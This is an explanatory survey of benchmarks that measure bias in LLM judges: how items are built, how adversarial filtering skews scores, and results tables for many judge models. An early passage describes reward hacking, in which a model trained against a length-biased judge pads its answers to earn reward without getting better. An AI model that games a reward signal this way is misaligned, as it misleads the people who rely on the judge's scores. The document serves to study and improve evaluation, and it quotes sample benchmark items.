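# Benchmarks for bias in LLM judges: item construction, coverage and the limits of small test sets

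## What a judge-bias benchmark measures

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. Researchers turned to LLM judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and because older automatic metrics such as BLEU compare an answer with a fixed reference, which fails on open questions with many good answers. LLM judges are cheap to run. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) paid about a tenth of a US cent per comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-tier model, and about 1.5 cents with Claude Sonnet 4. A judge-bias benchmark is a set of test cases that measures how much a judge's verdicts change with things that should not matter, such as an answer's length, its formatting, or whether it comes first or second.

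LLM judges are mainly used to rank models and to train them. On MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two tests of chat assistants, a language model grades the answers, and the grades determine the assistants' ranking. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes whole leaderboards of this kind, whose makers check them against established ones such as Chatbot Arena. In training, the judge's output serves as a reward, and the training procedure adjusts a model until its answers earn more of it. A bias can do more damage here than in a ranking. If a judge overrates long answers, the model can earn more reward by writing longer ones without getting better at the task. This is a form of reward hacking, which *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) singles out as a particular concern. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges also select training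 data and help to build other benchmarks.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

Most bias benchmarks test pairwise verdicts. The judge receives an instruction and two answers, and chooses the better one. Some set-ups also allow a tie.

A generative judge writes its verdict as text. In Soumik's experiments, the model had to return a short structured record containing its reasoning and a verdict of "A", "B" or "tie". A benchmark score applies to a model together with its prompt, because the prompt can change the score considerably. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 with a bare prompt averaged 73.1% correct on the paper's four sets of deliberately misleading items. It averaged 82.8% when the prompt added general rules and made the model first write its own criteria and reference answer.

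A reward model, which some papers call a "discriminative judge", outputs a single number per answer. To compare two answers, it scores each in a separate run, and the higher score wins. If the first answer gets 4.1 and the second 3.6, the first wins, and the gap of 0.5 gives some idea of how clear the win was. Because the model scores each answer alone, neither their order nor a remark in the prompt comparing them can affect the result. Zhou and colleagues therefore drop three of their twelve bias types when they test reward models, which cuts the test from 4,504 items to 3,004.

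Generative judges can also score single answers. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this method for two of the twelve bias types in their benchmark, CALM, because these are hard to set up as a choice between answers. One is a judge's preference for its own writing, and the other is a change in score when the judge learns that someone has revised the answer.

### Judge bias and judge error

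Zhou and colleagues formally define bias for their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench. A judge *J* takes an instruction *I*, a set of answers *R* and a context *C*, and returns a signal *s*, which may be a score or a ranking. The context is everything else in the prompt, such as a remark that most people prefer the second answer.

$$J(I, R, C) \to s$$

Write *Q(I, Rᵢ)* for the quality of answer *Rᵢ* as a response to the instruction. In the ideal case the verdict depends on these qualities and on nothing else:

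$$J(I, R, C) = f(\{Q(I, R_i)\})$$

Real answers also have attributes *Zᵢ* that are irrelevant to the task, such as tone, length or layout, and these can enter the verdict along with the context:

$$J(I, R, C) = f(\{Q(I, R_i)\}, \{Z_i\}, C)$$

The judge is biased if changes in *Z* or *C* systematically shift its verdicts while every *Q* stays fixed. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines bias similarly for judges that score one answer at a time. Let *x* be the filled-in prompt and *T* a rewrite that changes only the surface of the answer and keeps its facts and logic. An unbiased judge gives the same score on average before and after the rewrite, so E[*s*(*T*(*x*))] = E[*s*(*x*)].

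A bias is systematic, meaning that the changes it causes in a judge's verdicts lean one way. One changed verdict proves little, because a judge may change its verdict on a pair by chance. When Zhou and colleagues added irrelevant features to their items, 1,087 verdicts of GPT-3.5-Turbo went from right to wrong and only 118 from wrong to right. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the counts were 384 and 291, a much smaller imbalance in the same direction.

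Keeping *Q* fixed is hard because someone has to decide what counts as quality. Soumik, for example, showed judges the same content in markdown (headings, bullets, bold type) and in plain prose. On 30 such pairs, four of five judges chose the markdown version between 73% and 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. The judges' preference for markdown was strongest for mathematics, coding and factual questions and weakest for creative writing. Soumik concedes that on technical answers the judges may be responding to a real gain in readability. If readability is part of *Q*, some of the measured bias is a response to quality. The formula doesn't specify what belongs to *Q*, so each benchmark's designers decide this when they choose which features to treat as irrelevant.

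Judge error differs from bias in that the wrong verdict comes from missing knowledge or faulty reasoning. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which a question asks for the square root of 36. One answer gives 6, because 6 times 6 is 36, and the other gives 7, claiming that 7 times 7 is 36. A judge that prefers the second answer has failed at arithmetic, and no irrelevant feature of the answers is needed to explain the mistake.

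Suppose a judge compares two answers to the question of which is larger, 0.9 or 0.11. One says only that 0.9 is larger. The other says that 0.11 is larger "according to the *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy* (Vol. 4)", a source invented for this example. A judge that picks the second answer may have been swayed by the citation, which would be bias, or it may just be bad at decimals. A single verdict can't distinguish the two, but showing the judge the same pair without the citation can help. If it now picks the right answer, the citation changed its verdict. If it is still wrong, error is the likelier explanation.

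This is why Zhou and colleagues count only those verdicts that were right before they added the feature. The precaution matters even for strong judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 727 of the 4,504 items wrong in their original form, well above the 384 that it lost afterwards. A benchmark that shows only the version with the feature would lump the two groups together. (The 727 need not all be pure error, since ordinary answers already differ in length and style, and some of the human labels may be wrong.)

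Researchers disagree about where to draw the boundary between bias and judge error. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) includes "familiar knowledge bias" among the six types in its benchmark, EvalBiasBench. One item asks what somebody means by "I was too shy. I just kept the ice there." The wrong answer explains the familiar idiom of breaking the ice, which is the opposite of what the sentence says. Zhou and colleagues reclassify this bias as judge error, along with CALM's "fallacy-oversight bias", the tendency to overlook bad reasoning when the final result is right. They are probably correct about what the ice example can show, because the same words make the answer both familiar and wrong, so removing the familiarity would also change the answer's quality. Judges could still be biased towards familiar text, but an item of this kind cannot isolate that bias.

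### From three findings to dedicated benchmarks

Much of the later work builds on *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, in which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) examined three suspected biases. To test for position bias, they had GPT-3.5 write two similar answers to each opening question of MT-Bench and asked Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to compare them. All three judges showed a strong position bias, and most favoured whichever answer came first. To test for verbosity bias, they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded them with repetition. They reached no conclusion about self-enhancement bias, in which a judge favours its own answers, because they had too little data and the differences were small.

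Dedicated benchmarks followed within months. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, tested six biases with a benchmark called CoBBLEr. Some have names from psychology, such as the bandwagon effect, in which a supposed majority opinion sways the judge. Zeng and colleagues released LLMBar a month later. LLMBar is meant to test whether judges can tell which answer follows the instruction, but in most items the wrong answer has some surface appeal, such as a more polished tone, so later authors also treat it as a bias benchmark. EvalBiasBench came in 2024, with items selected, edited or written by hand for named bias types.

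After that, most items were machine-made. CALM uses a language model to insert the bias. *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) introduces sets for four bias types to train and test a separate model that detects biased verdicts. Three more test sets appeared in 2026: JudgeBiasBench, JudgeBench-Pro (Lai and colleagues), and Soumik's controlled pairs for comparing ways to reduce bias.

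Later evidence for the three biases originally suspected is mixed. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports all three in judges that handle images as well as text, but Soumik found almost no position bias in five judges tested between April and June 2025, and attributes the change to better training.

### The parts of a benchmark

Each item consists of an instruction, two answers and a label for the correct verdict. In LLMBar the label is always 1 or 2, the number of the better answer. In Soumik's set the correct verdict is a tie for 350 of the 375 pairs, so any consistent preference on those pairs points to bias.

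Labels need care because people often disagree about which answer in an ordinary pair is better. Zeng and colleagues report that human annotators agreed 63% of the time on MT-Bench and 66% on AlpacaFarm, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They kept only pairs with an objectively better answer, and their own annotators agreed 94% of the time. CALM mostly avoids the problem by testing whether a verdict stays the same after the change, regardless of which answer was right.

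The list of bias types determines which biases the benchmark can detect, and the scoring rule turns verdicts into a number for each type. EvalBiasBench reports plain accuracy, while CALM reports the share of verdicts that stay unchanged. JudgeBiasBench reports the share of right verdicts that turn wrong, and Soumik reports a score whose sign gives the direction of the preference. The sample size determines how much each of these numbers can vary by chance.

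Most benchmarks combine the bias types into an overall score and rank the judges by it. This score can hide poor results on a single type. GPT-4o scored 86.9% on EvalBiasBench overall but 50.0% on "empty reference" items, where the instruction asks for something like a summary but leaves out the text. The good answer points out the omission, and the bad one invents the missing content. The overall score also depends on how many items each type has. Length items make up about 21% of EvalBiasBench and about 6% of JudgeBiasBench.

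| Benchmark | Source | Year | Total items | Items per bias type | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | Zeng and colleagues | 2023 | 419 | Not sorted by bias type; 100 natural items, then 134, 92, 47 and 46 by method | Edited human-preference pairs, plus misleading pairs that the authors checked by hand |
| CoBBLEr | Koo and colleagues | 2023 | 50 questions, 6,000 answer pairs | Six types tested on the same questions | Answers from 16 models, compared in all pairs |
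| EvalBiasBench | Park and colleagues | 2024 | 80 | 17, 14, 13, 12, 12, 12 | Hand-crafted |
| CALM | Ye and colleagues | 2025 | 1,439 source items | 150, 439 or 500 for each of twelve types | Automated changes to answers or prompts |
| Four bias sets | Yang and colleagues | 2025 | 2,000 | 500 for each of four types | Each item in an original and a biased version |
| JudgeBiasBench | Zhou and colleagues | 2026 | 4,504 | 291 to 500 for each of twelve types | Bias added to human-labelled pairs; a second model checks the rewritten ones |
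| JudgeBench-Pro | Lai and colleagues | 2026 | 1,178 | About 118 on average over ten types | Bias added by a model; only items that fooled a chosen judge, then manual checks |
| Controlled pairs | Soumik | 2026 | 375 | Length 75, position 50, style 100, model origin 150 | Machine-made pairs, most of which should tie |

The totals are not all counts of the same thing. Park and colleagues count 80 items, show each in both orders, and report results for 160. Soumik also shows 50 style pairs in both orders, but counts them as 100. CALM's twelve tests total 4,356 items, all drawn from the same 1,439. The figures for CoBBLEr's questions and models come from *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), a later study that reused the benchmark. With 16 models, there are 120 pairs per question. Koo and colleagues themselves report more than 630,000 comparisons, which is the number of verdicts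 across all the judges they tested.

The number of different questions in a benchmark is often a better measure of how much evidence it holds than the number of items. JudgeBench-Pro has 1,178 items, but they derive from at most 620 original pairs, with up to ten variants of each. Soumik's first 200 pairs come from 50 questions, each used four times. If a judge misinterprets one of those questions, the same error can affect the results for several bias types.

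## Hand-written items and items chosen because judges fail them

EvalBiasBench has only 80 items, which Park and colleagues made one at a time. They collected mistakes that judges had made on existing tests, guessed what had misled the judges, and then wrote or edited items to test each guess, rather than starting from a list of biases. LLMBar, one of the tests they drew on, was built more mechanically. A panel of judges tried each candidate item, and only those that the panel mostly got wrong went forward. Both methods favour items that some particular judge has already failed. This makes the tests hard, but a low score may partly reflect how the items were chosen.

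### From mistakes to bias types

Park and colleagues began their work on EvalBiasBench by running six judges on benchmarks with known right answers, including LLMBar and HHH, a set of answer pairs about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The judges were a GPT-4 and a GPT-3.5 model from OpenAI, the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3, and Prometheus 2 and Auto-J, two open models trained specifically to judge.

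They then read the wrong verdicts and looked for a pattern. For example, if judges had often preferred wrong answers full of figures and citations, the guess would be that such details impress a judge whether or not the answer is right. To test a guess, they took more examples with the same pattern from existing test sets and wrote others themselves. They kept the guess if the judges consistently did worse on these examples, and rejected it if most judges did not. They rejected several guesses this way, including one that judges prefer bullet points. The paper gives no numerical threshold for keeping a guess, so the decision rests on the authors' reading of the results.

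Six bias types survived. Besides empty reference and familiar knowledge, they are:

- length, where the wrong answer is much longer than the right one;
- concreteness, where the wrong answer contains citations, numbers or technical terms;
- content continuation, where the instruction comes with a text and the wrong answer carries on the text instead of doing the task;
- nested instruction, where the text contains a request of its own and the wrong answer responds to that. If the task were to translate "What is the capital of France?", such an answer would be "Paris".

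Park and colleagues left out position bias because it is not a property of any particular pair of answers. They measured it separately by swapping the order of the answers.

The benchmark started from the examples that had confirmed a bias. Some were discarded, others were edited and new ones were written until all the authors agreed that each item had one objectively right answer and that the wrong answer showed the intended bias. They do not report how many of the 80 items are new and how many come from older tests.

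### The cap on length

A wrong answer with a citation and two statistics tends to be longer than a plain right answer. A judge may pick it because of the extra length, so the item provides little evidence about concreteness. For the five types other than length, the authors therefore needed to know how much longer a wrong answer could be before the judge's verdicts became less accurate.

They took the LLMBar items and grouped them by the ratio *r* of the wrong answer's length to the right answer's length. They then measured the accuracy of one judge in each group. This judge was a Llama 3 8B model that they had trained on about 268,000 human preference examples. Length seemed to become influential once *r* passed 2.0, so they edited the answers until neither was twice as long as the other:

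$$\tfrac{1}{2} < r < 2$$

The threshold is useful but rough, so the cap limits the influence of length without removing it. The threshold comes from a single judge, and another judge might react to a smaller difference. The answers in the LLMBar items also differ in more than length, since many of the long wrong ones come from a stronger model than the right ones and may be more polished.

### An item about exercise and mental health

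One of the concreteness items asks whether exercise is good for mental health. The first answer cites a 2019 study, published by the APA, as finding that at least 200 minutes of vigorous exercise a week greatly reduces symptoms and can even bring about a cure. It doesn't name the condition. The second answer says that regular exercise can improve mental health and suggests trying it when life is hard. The label marks the second answer as better.

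The first answer has 27 words and the second 16, a ratio of about 1.7, which is inside the cap. GPT-4o chose the second answer. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B, Auto-J, Prometheus 2 and PandaLM, another model trained to judge, all chose the first. The explanations some of them wrote fit the diagnosis of concreteness bias well. Auto-J rated the first answer higher for accuracy because it cited a specific study, though nothing in the prompt showed that the study existed or had found what the answer claimed.

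The correct label for this item is also less clear-cut than it would be for an arithmetic mistake. If the study were real and had found what the first answer claims, some readers would think that answer more informative. A judge that cannot look the study up has to notice that a cure is an implausibly strong claim and that the answer never names the illness. The authors all agreed that the second answer was objectively better, and they are probably right.

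### Results from 2024

The percentages below, from Park and colleagues, are based on two verdicts per item, one for each order of the answers. A judge that guessed would score about 50%. The last column shows whether the model was among the six whose mistakes led to the bias types. All of these models are now several generations old, so the scores mainly show how judges performed in 2024.

| Judge | All (80 items) | Length (17) | Concreteness (14) | Empty reference (13) | Content continuation (12) | Nested instruction (12) | Familiar knowledge (12) | Source of the bias types |
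|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.9 | 91.2 | 92.9 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 91.7 | 95.8 | No |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.0 | 61.8 | 89.3 | 65.4 | 95.8 | 66.7 | 75.0 | Yes |
| Phi-3 medium | 53.8 | 47.1 | 78.6 | 15.4 | 83.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 | No |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.2 | 23.5 | 53.6 | 61.5 | 79.2 | 41.7 | 58.3 | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.0 | 20.6 | 60.7 | 30.8 | 87.5 | 33.3 | 45.8 | Yes |
| Auto-J 13B | 37.5 | 11.8 | 46.4 | 46.2 | 70.8 | 37.5 | 20.8 | Yes |
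| Llama 2 70B | 35.6 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 53.8 | 62.5 | 20.8 | 37.5 | No |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 34.4 | 17.6 | 46.4 | 46.2 | 29.2 | 25.0 | 45.8 | This size or the next |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 33.8 | 14.7 | 57.1 | 30.8 | 54.2 | 12.5 | 37.5 | This size or the last |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 33.7 | 35.3 | 42.9 | 3.8 | 62.5 | 12.5 | 45.8 | No |
| PandaLM | 18.1 | 0.0 | 14.3 | 7.7 | 41.7 | 16.7 | 37.5 | No |
| RM-Mistral-7B (reward model) | 75.0 | 47.1 | 100.0 | 69.2 | 91.7 | 58.3 | 91.7 | No |
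| Eurus-RM-7B (reward model) | 60.0 | 41.2 | 71.4 | 84.6 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 33.3 | No |

Of GPT-4o's 21 wrong verdicts, 13 were on empty-reference items. Llama 3 8B, a far weaker judge overall, did better on those items (61.5% against 50.0%), but with only 13 items the gap could easily be luck. The code that Park and colleagues released includes an example of the pattern. The whole instruction is "explain like im 5", with nothing to explain. One answer asks what the user would like explained, and the other describes a cancer experiment on mice that nobody had mentioned.

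PandaLM and Llama 2 70B both scored 0% on length. Each judged 17 pairs in two orders and chose the wrong answer all 34 times, so they were not guessing. The eleven generative judges in the table averaged 29% on length, the hardest type, and 70% on content continuation, the easiest.

Park and colleagues suggest that the trained judges learned this preference from their training data. In most of these data sets, the answers marked as better are usually longer, partly because many came from GPT-4, which tends to write at length. This may well be true of PandaLM, but it doesn't fully explain the pattern, because Llama 2 70B, a general chat model that wasn't trained as a judge, did just as badly.

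The length results also provide a partial check on the cap. Llama 2 70B chose wrongly on every length item but was right on half the concreteness items, where the difference in length is smaller. Its concreteness score would probably have been lower if length alone had driven its verdicts on both types. PandaLM scored only 14.3% on concreteness, and length may still have influenced its verdicts.

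Two reward models with about 7 billion parameters did better than most of the generative judges, and one of them equalled Llama 3 70B. Park and colleagues speculate that the reward models did well because their training directly widens the gap between the scores of good and bad answers.

### How LLMBar's five subsets came about

LLMBar contains four adversarial sets and one ordinary set, Natural, which has 100 items from two existing collections of human preferences. Zeng and colleagues checked the pairs by hand because many of the original labels reflected only the annotator's taste. They discarded one pair in which the task was to ask any yes-or-no question and the annotator had preferred a question about lunch to one about a meeting. They repaired others, including one with an instruction to "invert" a sentence about snow-covered trees. This could mean negating the sentence or changing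 its word order, so they rewrote the instruction to ask for a syntactic inversion and corrected the answer to match.

The adversarial sets differ in where their attractive wrong answers come from.

- **Neighbor (134 items).** A program finds another instruction that is similar to the original but not too similar. A weak model answers the original, and a stronger model or a person answers the similar one. In one item, the instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with side 4, the right answer is just "96", and the wrong answer explains the general formula. (The weak model had actually said 144, and the authors corrected it.)
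- **GPTInst (92 items).** GPT-4 writes the similar instruction and ChatGPT answers it. One item asks what "smaller fish to fry" means, and the wrong answer explains "bigger fish to fry". The variety is lower than in Neighbor, because GPT-4 tended to swap one phrase for a related one.
- **GPTOut (47 items).** GPT-4 answers the original instruction but has orders to be unhelpful without showing it. Asked to make up a nickname, it offered "Nickname".
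- **Manual (46 items).** The authors wrote these themselves. One asks what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The right answer says in one sentence that there was an independence referendum, while the wrong one describes the region's culture and politics at length and never mentions the vote.

The benchmark's makers selected its adversarial items by adversarial filtering, which means keeping items that a chosen judge tends to get wrong. Four judges, all based on ChatGPT, compared each item's two answers in both orders, giving eight verdicts. The makers discarded the item if most of the verdicts were right. They then checked and corrected the remaining items by hand.

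The table shows how much a judge's accuracy depends on the subset. The results from Zeng and colleagues are for a bare prompt, and the ChatGPT they tested is the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

| Judge | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.5 | 79.1 | 86.4 | 74.5 | 76.1 | Park and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.5 | 20.1 | 28.8 | 40.4 | 34.8 | Park and colleagues |
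| GPT-4 | 93.5 | 64.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 | Zeng and colleagues |
| ChatGPT | 79.0 | 17.9 | 29.3 | 43.6 | 37.0 | Zeng and colleagues |
| PaLM 2 | 82.0 | 51.1 | 66.8 | 62.8 | 62.0 | Zeng and colleagues |
| Llama 2 70B | 77.0 | 19.0 | 25.5 | 55.3 | 30.4 | Zeng and colleagues |

GPT-3.5's accuracy at judging whether an answer follows an instruction falls from 80.5% on Natural to 20.1% on Neighbor. It looks like a decent judge on Natural, but on Neighbor its verdicts would be more accurate if reversed. Both figures depend on how the makers found the items, so neither is a general measure of GPT-3.5's accuracy at this task.

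Even the order of difficulty changes from judge to judge. The hardest subset is Neighbor for GPT-4 and GPTOut for GPT-4o. Zeng and colleagues worried that GPT-4 might have an unfair advantage on GPTOut because it wrote the wrong answers there, but their results show little sign of this. With their best prompt, GPT-4 scored 72.3% on GPTOut, lower than on any other subset.

The filter also affects *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, whose "Chat Hard" section consists of all 419 LLMBar items and 37 from MT-Bench. A reward model's score on that section therefore depends heavily on which answers ChatGPT misjudged in 2023.

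### What selection on failure does to a score

Suppose a judge takes a test of 1,000 equally hard items and gets 20% of them wrong at random, and somebody publishes the 200 failures as a benchmark. The judge's recorded score on these items is 0%, because only its failures were selected. If it judges them again, it will get about 80% right, because these items are no harder than the rest. A second judge that is equally good will also score about 80%. A table comparing the first judge's recorded 0% with the second judge's 80% would show an 80-point difference between two equally good judges.

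Real failures are not all random. Write *pᵢ* for the chance that the judge fails item *i* on any one run. If the makers keep the items that it failed once, the share of these that it should fail again is

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i p_i}$$

When every *pᵢ* is 0.2, this comes to 40/200, or 20%. Suppose instead that the judge always fails 150 of the 1,000 items and fails the other 850 about 5.9% of the time, for another 50 failures and the same total of 200. On a rerun of those 200 items, the judge fails the same 150 and about 3 of the remaining 50. It therefore fails about 153 of the 200, and its accuracy is about 24%.

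A second judge with the same overall accuracy may share the weakness and also score about 24%, or it may be weak on quite different items and score about 80% on these 200, as it would on any other 200.

| What caused the 200 failures | Same judge, recorded run | Same judge, rerun | Equally good second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Mostly a weakness that both judges share | 0% | 24% | 24% |
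| Mostly a weakness of this judge only | 0% | 24% | 80% |

A rerun can therefore show how much of the failure was due to chance, but finding out whether a weakness is general requires testing other judges that weren't used to select the items.

Chance is probably a small part of the problem for most judges. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four judges repeat the same comparisons ten times, always with the same model version and with the temperature at zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from the output. Gemini 2.5 Pro still changed its verdict about 5% of the time. The changes were concentrated in close calls: on items where it ever wavered, the rate was about 40%. Across the judges the rate ran from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7%. If 5% of verdicts on 1,000 items change between runs, and half of these go from wrong to right, then 25 of the 200 failures come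 right, and the rerun score is 12.5%. That is a long way from 80%, though it is still enough to disturb a ranking of similar judges. (Ayyagari used ordinary benchmark questions, and items designed to mislead may behave differently.)

LLMBar's filter keeps even fewer items by chance because it uses eight verdicts. If each verdict were wrong at random 20% of the time, independently of the others, only about 56 of 1,000 items would get the four or more errors needed to stay in. In the case with 150 permanent failures, fewer than one of the other 850 items would get through. The eight verdicts are not independent, since all four judges share a base model, but using several verdicts still reduces the effect of chance. Repetition doesn't help with the last row of the table, however, because if ChatGPT has a weakness of its own, it will fail the same item all eight times.

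### Whose weakness is it?

Zeng and colleagues caution that the filter makes the adversarial sets harder for judges based on ChatGPT. Llama 2 70B, which was not used in the filtering, scored about the same as ChatGPT on both Natural (77.0% against 79.0%) and Neighbor (19.0% against 17.9%), so most of ChatGPT's drop on Neighbor seems to reflect a weakness that the two models share. PaLM 2, however, scored only three points higher than ChatGPT on Natural but 33 points higher on Neighbor. PaLM 2 may have been less easily distracted by a polished answer, or the filter may have lowered ChatGPT's score because ChatGPT was used to select the items. These figures alone can't separate the two explanations.

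Choosing items because one model fails them could also lower the scores of related models. Zeng and colleagues tested two reward models that differed in who had labelled their training data. The one trained on labels from language models scored 17.9% on Neighbor, and the one trained on human labels scored 38.1%. Their scores on Natural were only two points apart. One possible reason is that the first had picked up weaknesses from the models that labelled its data.

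The best evidence on filtering comes from an earlier generation of language models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language-understanding tests with each of 18 models and compared the results. They used a version of AFLite, which first uses the filtering model to turn each example into a list of numbers. It then trains many simple classifiers on random portions of the data, removes the examples that most of them get right, and repeats until few easy ones are left. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) reports that AFLite typically cuts accuracy by 15% to 35%.

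Filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where guessing would score about 33%. The choice of filter also changed the ranking. A model tested on items that its own base model had filtered usually fell several places and never rose. In a smaller comparison, Phang and colleagues found a similar effect with items that people had written to fool a particular model. In two rounds of such a test, most models scored about as well as guessing, while the target model scored well below that.

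Filtering has been found to favour examples on which human annotators disagree, so a low score may partly reflect doubtful labels. LLMBar seems to have avoided this problem through its manual checks. In a sample, two of its authors agreed on 57 of 60 adversarial items and 18 of 20 Natural ones.

Phang and colleagues worked with small models, each trained for one task, and a judge that follows a prompt may differ from these in many ways. Their advice still applies to judges. They recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the filtering model to measure how hard the filtered test is.

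### How far this applies to EvalBiasBench

EvalBiasBench started from errors made by six judges, though it did not use an automatic filter. Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Auto-J, Prometheus 2 and GPT-3.5 were among those six and also appear in the results, although the paper names one version of GPT-3.5 as the one tested in its text and another in its tables. Some items may have been selected twice, first for LLMBar because ChatGPT misjudged them and then for EvalBiasBench because one of the six judges did.

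Scores on filtered items can differ greatly between versions of the same model, so a penalty for one version may not carry over to the next. Zeng and colleagues made an additional set of items, again filtered against ChatGPT, in which the instruction asks for an unhelpful answer. With the same prompt, the March 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 84.7% on this set and the June version scored 20.3%.

Three features of the procedure should keep the effect small in EvalBiasBench. A bias type had to hurt most of the six judges, so one model's weakness would not have been enough to include it. The authors also edited many items and wrote others from scratch, and a judge's failure on an item is weak evidence of how it would do after the answers have changed. Finally, they ran the judges with settings meant to give the same verdict every time, which reduces the influence of chance.

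The scores are consistent with a small effect. The table's six generative judges from the source list (counting both sizes of Prometheus 2) averaged 46.2% over the whole benchmark, and the other five averaged 45.6%. If the effect were large, one might expect the source judges to score lower than the others. This is weak evidence, since the two groups are not equally capable. Without GPT-4o, the second group's average drops to 35.3%.

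*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety for Japanese language models, includes a more careful check of this kind. It compares 15 models from the families that helped filter its questions with three from other families. A further test subtracts each model's average and each question's average from the scores, so that neither a strong model nor an easy question can produce a difference. A similar check on EvalBiasBench would need a record of which judges' mistakes each item came from, which Park and colleagues do not provide.

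Reusing examples causes a separate problem. A bias type was accepted because the six judges did badly on examples of it, and some of those examples then went into the benchmark. When the same judges do badly on them again, this is not new evidence that the bias exists. The results for outside judges are more informative. PandaLM and Llama 2 70B had no part in finding the length bias, and both failed every length item, so selection on their own past failures cannot explain their results.

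These scores can't be used to estimate how often judges go wrong in practice, even after correcting for overlap. An item made to expose a weakness can show that the weakness exists, but the benchmark's makers decide how many such items to include. PandaLM's score of 0% doesn't measure how often an ordinary pair contains a long wrong answer and a short right one.

### What writing by hand gains and loses

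Writing items by hand makes it easier to get the labels right. An author who finds a pair unclear can change the instruction, correct an answer or drop the pair, as Zeng and colleagues did with the inverted sentence and the cube. Hand-writing also gives some control over what causes a failure. The length cap is the clearest example, since someone had to shorten or lengthen answers without changing the feature under test.

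One of the length items shows that the control is incomplete. The task is to write a quick adventure story containing the words "sailors" and "boat". The short story uses both words. The long one, about a captain, a treasure map and a dragon, uses neither, but GPT-4o and five other judges preferred it. Prometheus 2's explanation stated that both stories included the required words. This mistake may have come from the long story's length, which perhaps made it seem more thorough, or from a failure to check for the words. Testing the judge on a short story that also lacks the words could help distinguish these causes. If it still missed the omission, length would not be the main reason. EvalBiasBench has no such matching versions.

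Another reason to write items by hand in 2023 and 2024 was that models were bad at producing them. When Park and colleagues later needed a large set of misleading answers for training, they asked GPT-4 to write wrong answers with a specified bias. They struggled to get answers that were difficult enough, so they asked for particular kinds of error instead. Zeng and colleagues had similar trouble with GPTOut. Most of GPT-4's deliberately unhelpful answers were either correct or obviously silly, such as one that explained a fraction by saying that the number 4 was playing hide and seek. ChatGPT almost never wrote a similar instruction that was suitable for GPTInst. This reason has weakened as models have improved, and later benchmarks have models insert a chosen bias into an answer.

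Park and colleagues acknowledge that EvalBiasBench may lack variety, because they took some items from existing tests and made up the rest themselves. They also say that some of the deceptive answers are artificial, and that the models people want to compare might never write anything like them. They recommend the benchmark only as a supporting one, alongside others. Zeng and colleagues likewise say that LLMBar could be more diverse and closer to real use, and that it covers only single exchanges, not longer conversations.

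## Items made by adding a bias to existing answers

Injecting a bias into existing answers is faster than writing items by hand, and it leaves an unbiased version of each item for comparison. Zhou and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench from pairs of answers that people had already compared, and used a language model to add an irrelevant feature to most of the pairs. Researchers can then test a judge on these pairs with and without the feature.

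### The JudgeBiasBench pipeline

For each of the twelve bias types, Zhou and colleagues drew 500 pairs at random from HelpSteer3-Preference, a large collection in which people marked the better of two answers. For every type except length, they took only pairs whose worse answer was at most twice as long as the better one, a limit borrowed from Park and colleagues. They then added the bias in one of four ways:

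- Rewriting covers length, authority, formatting (which the paper calls "beauty"), assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness. Gemini 2.0 Flash edits both answers, removing or weakening the feature in the better one and adding it to the worse one. For authority bias, the better answer would lose its citations and the worse one would gain some.
- Added context covers two types and leaves the answers alone. For bandwagon bias, the prompt gains a statement that most people prefer the worse answer. For "superficial reflection" bias, the better answer comes first and the words "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" follow it, as if the second answer were a considered correction.
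- Reordering covers position bias. The better answer comes first in the original version and second in the changed one.
- Identity statements cover gender and race. The better answer gains an opening such as "I am a woman", and the worse answer stays as it was.

A rewrite can accidentally make the worse answer the better one, so Zhou and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compare the two answers again in every item with a rewrite or an identity statement. They dropped an item if the model disagreed with the original human label. This removed about a third of these 4,500 items, leaving 3,004. They did not apply this check to the 1,500 items for the other three types, so the total is 4,504.

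Two doctoral students then checked 100 of the surviving rewritten items. They recorded whether the feature was present and whether the better answer was still better if they ignored the feature.

| Bias type | Kept out of 500 | Checked by people | Feature present | Order preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 291 | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Authority | 380 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Formatting | 304 | 16 | 16 | 14 |
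| Assertiveness | 351 | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Sycophancy | 295 | 16 | 13 | 16 |
| Sentiment | 397 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Concreteness | 362 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Gender | 327 | 0 | – | – |
| Race | 297 | 0 | – | – |
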